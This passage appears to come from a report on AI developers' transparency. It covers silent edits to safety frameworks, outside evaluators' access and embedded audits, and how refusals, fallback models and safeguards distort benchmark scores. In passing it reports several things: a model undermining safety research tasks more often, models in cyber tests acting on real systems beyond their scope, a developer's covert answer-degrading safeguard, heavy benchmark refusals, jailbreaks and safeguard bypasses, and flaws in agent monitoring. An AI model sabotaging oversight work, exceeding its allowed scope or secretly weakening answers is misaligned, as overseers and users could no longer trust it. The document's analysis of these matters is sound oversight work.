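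A developer can avoid most silent changes by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic did so for five of the eight revisions that Zhu lists. Zhu counts redlined revisions as having no silent changes, but traced only one of them, from Anthropic's version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts of the revision mentioned only three. The redline did not make clear the direction of the other two, so readers also need an explanation of the edits.

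Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without changing its version number. Most differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling. In March 2025, however, Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable ones to only those that exceed them.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 and was the policy's largest recent revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes, in which Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26.

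Anthropic announced the most important change openly. Under version 2.2, it would pause the training of any model that needed stricter security until that security was in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last only as long as Anthropic kept a significant lead. Anthropic explained at length that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" and would separately set out what the whole industry should do.

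Readers of that explanation would have missed other changes. Version 2.2 required a full assessment after six months of further improvements, or when a model had notably improved on tests in risky fields, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods). In version 3.0, Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. It announced the new schedule but not the end of the fourfold trigger, so Zhu counts the change as partly announced. A fixed schedule is easier for outsiders to check, but a model can improve a lot within a few months.

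Another 27 changes were completely silent. For example, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a defined threshold. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and its account of the revision did not connect the removed commitments to that document. The original commitments included testing by renowned outside experts and independent checks of the risk assessment. The new document refers more generally to regular testing and independent review.

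The case shows why an explanation's length is a poor guide to its completeness. Anthropic's account was more than 14,000 words long, but Zhu found only three separately listed items in it. Across the eight revisions, developers that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), while word count was more weakly correlated with the strict rate (−0.24). With only eight data points, both figures are imprecise.

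### Do developers hide the changes that weaken their promises?

Zhu's most quoted finding will probably be that 75% of traced changes (230 of 306) weaken, remove or relocate a commitment. That figure counts removed commitments as weakenings but leaves out 173 new ones. Counting those as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share from 75% to 70%. Developers loosened most of the existing commitments they changed in substance, but they also added many new ones. A count can't show whether the additions make up for the losses, because dropping a promise to pause training carries the same weight as changing how often a committee meets.

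Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The gap was widest in Google DeepMind's change to 3.1, which fully announced 8 of 10 strengthenings and none of the 6 weakenings. By the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but more likely to be vague about the weakenings they did mention.

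For example, DeepMind's earlier revision, to version 3.0, changed the baseline for one threshold. The threshold had applied when AI made AI development "substantially" faster than in 2020–2024, for instance twice as fast. The new version compares the pace with "historical rates" instead. DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. If AI progress had already doubled in speed by 2026, the old threshold would count that as a doubling, but under the new one someone could argue that the faster pace had become part of the historical rate.

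The gap between 70% and 52% is suggestive but not firm. Zhu calculates a 2.2% probability of a difference this large arising by chance, but the calculation treats each change as independent, and one person or team may write the whole changelog for a revision. When each revision is considered separately, weakenings were more often silent in seven of eight. If both kinds of change were equally likely to be silent, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 7% of the time.

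The pattern is also not enough to establish a motive, since the people who write a changelog may simply be most interested in the new measures they worked on. A developer can also announce a weakening in full, as Meta did when it changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in its changelog. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. It replaced this promise with a clause that leaves outside testing to its discretion but, unlike Meta, did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

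### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model made the first pass over the changes, and Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, settled the doubtful cases. To check the results, Zhu had two other Claude models code a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00). They agreed less on whether the developer had announced it (0.59 and 0.60), falling below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

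Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on the same distinction. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances, and version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic's announcement covers the removal of hard unilateral commitments in general but doesn't mention this one. Zhu first coded the change as partly announced and later as announced, and either coding is reasonable.

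The pooled strict rate is more stable than the individual decisions. Rechecking 249 disputed cases changed it only from 67% to 64%, and on the sample, the two other models' codes gave rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after the recheck, so it depends far more on how generously someone reads a changelog. All the coders were Claude models, which could in principle have favored Anthropic, but Anthropic's strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average.

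Zhu's sample contains no system cards, so these rates can't be applied to edits of cards, where a changelog often records a single corrected number. Zhu also doesn't compare these policies with those in other industries, so the study doesn't show whether 64% is unusual for a company's voluntary policy. Zhu has published the coding sheet, which gives the old and new wording of each commitment, so a developer that disputes a verdict can point to the line in its changelog that announced the change.

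## Testing by outside evaluators, and what they are given access to

Comparing developers' documents shows how much they disclose, but someone outside the company has to test the model to check whether a disclosed result is right. An external evaluator may use the same product as any customer or get special access on terms agreed with the developer, often before release. Developers can report either kind of work in a system card as external testing.

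OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for pre-release testing by outsiders to GPT-4. The team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team would have had to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further) itself before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the released model. METR describes its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and wants formal commitments on access.

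### What evaluators can see, and for how long

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

Evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. White-box access covers all the internals and allows fine-tuning. Internal values can reveal behaviour that is too rare to find by asking. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100), but one who can read the probabilities can find it with a single query.

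Black-box tests also differ in which version of the model they use. Anthropic gives outside testers a version with its training against harmful answers, a version without it, or both. Testing without that training shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while testing with it is closer to showing what ordinary users can obtain. OpenAI gave testers both early snapshots and final launch candidates of o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Early snapshots leave more time for testing, but launch candidates are closer to the product. Some evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, which helps them distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back.

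The time outside evaluators get to test a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra time can reveal more serious problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. On further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time.

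Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL):

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | minor updates, low-risk models | "best practice" |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | significant jumps in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results | "more innovative" |

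The last column comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues matched the terms to the levels based on their own interpretation. In their scheme "best practice" is the lowest level, which could easily mislead someone who sees the phrase in a system card. Real arrangements may not fit a single level, because an evaluator can receive many internal documents and still have only black-box access to the model.

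### From testing models to auditing companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that testing models in isolation is not enough, because risk also depends on security, on how a company uses its models internally and on how it makes safety decisions. They propose audits in which outsiders check a company's claims against non-public evidence, including governance records and staff interviews.

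Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) to measure how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so by their account no audit available in January 2026 could rule out significant deception by a developer.

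The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms could withdraw their accreditation. Audit findings would expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to a model.

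Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work from such a system, so their support for more auditing is unsurprising. Their jobs also give them first-hand knowledge of the current terms of access. They report that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

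### Government institutes, firms and nonprofits

In November 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of cyber tasks that need no expertise and 36% of those at apprentice level. The US institute, since renamed CAISI, is a government body, but it tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, so its access depends on the developers' continued cooperation.

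Specialist groups usually cover one field each. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release snapshots and recent OpenAI models for deception, scheming and sabotage. Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and SecureBio covers biology. OpenAI lets outside labs use their own methods, which can reveal faults that OpenAI's tests are not designed to find.

METR has gone beyond testing single models. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extends this approach to several developers. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each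 developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates, so it can cover models that a company uses internally but has not released.

### Evaluators' findings and developers' summaries

A developer summarising an outside test in its own card can leave out important limits. In the opening summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic calls METR's testing "consistent with" its own conclusion that the model remains well below Anthropic's engineers at automated AI research. This is accurate, but the summary does not mention that METR's tasks were too easy to establish the conclusion on their own.

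The same summary reports that METR agreed with Anthropic and that Mythos 5 set a record on an outside test of prompt injection, but it omits UK AISI's less welcome finding. UK AISI found a roughly sevenfold rise in the undermining of safety research tasks, which Simula criticised Anthropic for playing down. The summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. That description can be true despite UK AISI's finding, because the overall comparison combines many kinds of behaviour.

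The testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the advantage of letting evaluators publish their own findings. The two institutes reported that jailbreaks had elicited answers the model's safeguards should have blocked. In the statement quoted by FedScoop, Anthropic welcomed the collaboration but did not mention the jailbreaks. OpenAI was more forthcoming about ChatGPT Agent. It published the success rate of CAISI's attack in a post that presented the collaboration as a way to find and fix such flaws. Developers probably find it easier to publicise a security flaw they can fix than a tendency in the model that they can't easily remove.

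### Outside cyber tests after July 2026

Cyber evaluators need unusual access because a model with its safeguards on would refuse much of the work. They ask developers to switch off classifiers, and some want internet access to make the test resemble a real attack. In July 2026, models in two outside evaluations went beyond the test and acted on real systems.

OpenAI (2026) described the conditions of both evaluations on 4 August. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the classifiers. It told the models which systems they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. Irregular had meant to keep its tests offline but misconfigured them.

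Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. OpenAI did not announce a halt, but promised to review its approach to outside tests. The review would cover how to identify high-risk tests, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate and monitor models, and when a test must stop. OpenAI also wanted clearer rules for reporting incidents. UK AISI identified the problem on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

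Stricter rules on internet access during tests could make the results less informative. A real attacker can download tools, so a model that fails without the internet might succeed with it. If developers allow only isolated tests, outside evaluators may underestimate how dangerous a model is.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named its first partner, Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they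 should report it.

The right to publish was disputed. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

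Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

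Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Independent publication would be especially valuable on this subject because Anthropic has doubts about its own verdict on Mythos 5. SecureBio does not yet have the right to publish independently, but Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

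### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedded evaluation in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI has since told METR and Redwood that it patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

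On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect such behaviour. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

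Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail. They differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | since October 2026 | six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | internal code, documents, some technical staff | close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | a handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
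| Publication | broad summary only | no veto on findings | own report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | evaluators could not disclose them | narrow; METR can object publicly | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about such a model. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are undecided.

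Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might discourage employees from reporting safety problems. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

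Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, without mentioning the commitment. His conclusion is fair for the first phase, though the programme still gives outsiders more access than most earlier tests did, including a four-month stay for Apollo.

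### Security, trade secrets and the evaluators' complaints

Developers have good reasons for some limits on evaluators' access. An evaluator with an unprotected model could misuse it, and a leak could show attackers how to get around classifiers. Evaluators can also be targets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

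Another concern is that information could reach rivals, because an evaluator may work for several developers. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding model architecture, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details when the work requires them. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

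These reasons support strict controls on how evaluators handle information. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the researchers and kept their devices on its premises. The same reasons are a weaker argument for controlling what evaluators conclude, but the two kinds of control are hard to separate when a trade secret is also evidence of risk. For example, Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but this information can also help an evaluator judge how capable a model is likely to be.

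The evaluators' complaint about time is well founded. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones is critical of the new programme, and its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged relying on the agents and the agents' weaker judgement. More staff, as well as more time, could have helped.

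Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up staff time at developers and can delay releases. They suggest agreed standards and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden. METR's proposals from October, which include private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access, would take less of developers' time. Transluce has secured part of what METR proposed. OpenAI can refuse its requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

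### What a result adds when the developer chose the tester

The choice of tester matters less when the tester can afford to refuse poor terms. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and relies on donors and public bodies, including UK AISI. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends partly on developers' goodwill, because it has accepted free computing credits from them and needs their permission for access. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

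Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in those businesses trusting the technology. Because of these ties, a report from Accenture that finds no problems will need more published evidence to be as convincing as one from an evaluator without them, though the ties don't make its future findings wrong.

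A clean report is more reassuring when the evaluator was more likely to find a fault and be able to report it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and evaluators never raise false alarms. If a short test would find the fault 30% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only to 15%. If deeper access raises the detection rate to 80%, a clean report lowers it to 5%. But if redactions then remove half of those findings and the evaluator cannot disclose that anything is missing, a report that looks clean lowers it only to 13%.

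It is pessimistic to assume that developers would use redactions to hide unwelcome conclusions, since the agreements allow redactions only to protect sensitive information. Still, secret redactions could cancel more than half the benefit of deeper access, and letting evaluators disclose that redactions were made would place little burden on developers. Readers can make less allowance for the developer's influence when a finding is unfavourable. For example, when UK AISI reports that a new model is more likely to undermine safety research, the fact that Anthropic chose the tester gives readers little reason to doubt the finding.

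## What independent researchers can test on released models

Few researchers get the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. Most people who test a frontier model use the same product customers use, which may behave differently from the model described in the system card. Safeguards can block a question or pass it to a weaker model, and the developer can change them between tests.

### One model, two products

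Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners, mainly organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic also planned to give a few biology researchers access to the model without the biology safeguards.

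In the system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5 to show what ordinary users get. It labelled which model it used, though two days after release it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures. The choice is sensible, but outsiders can check only the results for Fable 5, the model they can buy. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times as fast for the company's own experts. Outside biologists could not test this claim with Fable 5, because it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

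Anthropic also reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is an average over all users, many of whom never ask about biology or hacking, so the rate on a benchmark can be much higher.

### What a blocked question does to a score

Here is an invented example. The unrestricted model scores 80 on a benchmark, the fallback model scores 50, and 40% of the questions trigger a classifier. With fallback, the measured score is

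0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68

If the tester doesn't use fallback and counts blocked questions as failures, the score is 0.6 × 80, or 48. Leaving out the blocked questions gives 80, the unrestricted model's true score.

All three results assume that whether a question triggers the classifier is unrelated to its difficulty. Suppose the unrestricted model would score 95 on the flagged questions and 70 on the rest, with the overall average still 80. A tester who left out the flagged questions would report 70, and one who counted them as failures would report 42.

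How testers count refusals can greatly change a model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes two sets of scores that the testing company Vals AI published for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, meaning that Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th. About 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score therefore came from Opus 4.8. On Vals AI's overall index, which has fewer questions on restricted subjects, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%.

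On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Opus 4.8 could take over from Fable 5 partway through a task, so some results came from both models. The program that ran the model recorded each switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to identify those tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for tasks involving Opus 4.8.

Some leaderboards now include the fallback in the model's name. Artificial Analysis lists "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", where "Max" is the effort level. Readers can see from the label that the score is a blend, but they also need to know how much each model contributed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Opus 4.8 answered 9% of them. If Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, Fable 5 scored 48% on the others. If Opus 4.8 got them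 all wrong, Fable 5 scored 58%. That ten-point range is wider than Fable 5's seven-point lead over the next-best model, Opus 4.8.

The measure of fallback can also change. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks across its index. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because a task can use anywhere from a few tokens to many thousands.

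### When blocked questions differ from the rest

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model through Anthropic's programming interface on eight sets of questions. On six of them, the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions. The highest rate was on RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases from lists of symptoms. The model refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, so the test shows almost nothing about how well it can diagnose these diseases.

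Fable 5 refused to answer 17.4% of MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as failures and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Questions from the first stage of the exam, which focuses on basic science, made up 92% of the refusals but only 45% of the answered questions.

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that wherever Fable 5 answers, it is at least as accurate as the other models they tested. The MedQA results don't show this, because they compare Fable 5's score on the 1,051 questions it answered with the other models' scores on all 1,273. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the full set. The published counts imply that it scored between 95.1% and 99.2% on the 1,051 questions, so it may have beaten Fable 5. Comparing the models on the same questions would show whether it did, without any new runs.

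Okonkwo and colleagues also found that the interface listed Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals, which they saw as conflicting with Anthropic's description of fallback. The launch post does describe fallback as automatic. But according to the system card, the API blocks flagged requests unless the developer turns fallback on, so the product worked as documented.

Refusals can also dominate a test unrelated to hacking or biology. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict the response of software, such as a database or a game, to an action. Four Claude models refused many of the 1,632 tasks, nearly always because of safeguards against cyberattacks. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

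| Model | Tasks refused | Score, refusals as failures | Score, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 21.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 15.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 26.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | none | 49.6% | 49.6% |

On GlobeBench, Fable 5.1 scores three times as high as Fable 5 when refusals count as failures, but the two score the same when refusals are excluded, so the improvement probably comes from the safeguards. Anthropic claims in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly flag 60% fewer harmless requests. Fable 5.1 refused 49% fewer GlobeBench tasks than Fable 5, which is rough independent support for that claim.

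The last column is still an imperfect comparison, because each model answered a different set of tasks and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. On average, models succeeded on 43% of tasks in which the action changed nothing in the software, but on only 5% of tasks in which it also changed objects not named in the action. If the classifiers mostly blocked hard tasks, the scores in that column are too high.

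### Safeguards that change between tests

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in its first two months without changing the model's name.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Release, with broad blocks on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| 11 June | Card revised to describe a visible safeguard on frontier AI development |
| 12 June | Access suspended for all users |
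| 1 July | Access restored, with a new classifier that flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks cut by about 85% |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced the August change, also names Opus 5 as the fallback model instead of Opus 4.8. Anyone who repeated the July study by Okonkwo and colleagues after 7 August would probably find far fewer refusals and a higher overall score, even though the model's weights had not changed.

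Smaller changes can happen within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after release, the weaker model answered. A day later, Fable 5 answered the question normally. A tester therefore needs to record the date, the interface and the fallback setting along with the model's name.

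The suspension in June stopped all outside testing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of the safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, got a reply shortly before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June and an error message at 6:59. The public had had access to the model for just over three days and did not regain it for two and a half weeks.

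Data retention rules can also prevent tests that classifiers would allow. Anthropic required everything users sent to Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its official tests under that rule because its private games would have remained on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention, which could remove this obstacle for some testers.

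### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that gave no sign when it was active. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card's original description. The safeguard covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building systems to train a model across many machines. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

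Anthropic disclosed the policy in the 319-page card but not in the launch post, which lists the other safeguards. It adopted the policy because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good protections. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the developers it worried about most to ignore this prohibition.

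*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source researchers, AI safety experts and former Anthropic employees. One critic, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model for his own work. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for other subjects.

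Late on 10 June, the day after release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice or, in the API, return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the card to match the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. An invisible one, it said, could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

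A hidden reduction in quality is worse for measurement than a refusal. A tester can see which questions a model refused and report the score with and without them, but when the developer secretly weakens some answers, the tester sees only the total. Suppose a model scores 72 on a test of machine-learning engineering. The tester can't tell from the score whether 72 reflects the model's full ability or whether it would have scored 80 without a safeguard that lowered its score to 40 on a fifth of the questions (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72).

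The 0.03% estimate would not have helped, because requests that are rare in overall traffic can make up most of a specialised benchmark. The safeguard would have most affected tests of how well a model can develop other AI models, a capability that Anthropic and OpenAI both assess for safety reasons. Outside testers could have underestimated this capability without knowing. Even where the safeguard had no effect, a researcher who got a poor answer could not have ruled it out as the cause.

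To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the policy at launch, before anyone had detected the effect. It warned that users might see more false alarms once the safeguard was visible. Testers are still better off, because they can count visible blocks.

### Restricted and staged releases

Mythos 5 is an example of a restricted release, in which a developer publishes results for a model that most researchers cannot use. Anthropic kept this arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports in the models' card that Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, but only outside testers with special access can check this. Opus 5 is on general sale but presents a similar problem. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, exchanges that Opus 5's safeguards flag as cybersecurity risks fall back to Opus 4.8, though less often than with Fable 5.

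In a staged release, a developer gives more people access over time and often publishes results before the product is available. Google published benchmark scores for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, about two months before the public could use it. OpenAI published results for its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. The released version differed from the one that produced the December results, and ARC Prize measured lower scores for the released version.

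Developers have a good reason to release a dangerous capability slowly, since they can fix problems before many people have access. But early publicity then relies on figures that hardly any outsiders can check. If outsiders later get a different score, they may have tested a different version of the model, so the difference doesn't show that the original figure was wrong.

### Retired models and replication

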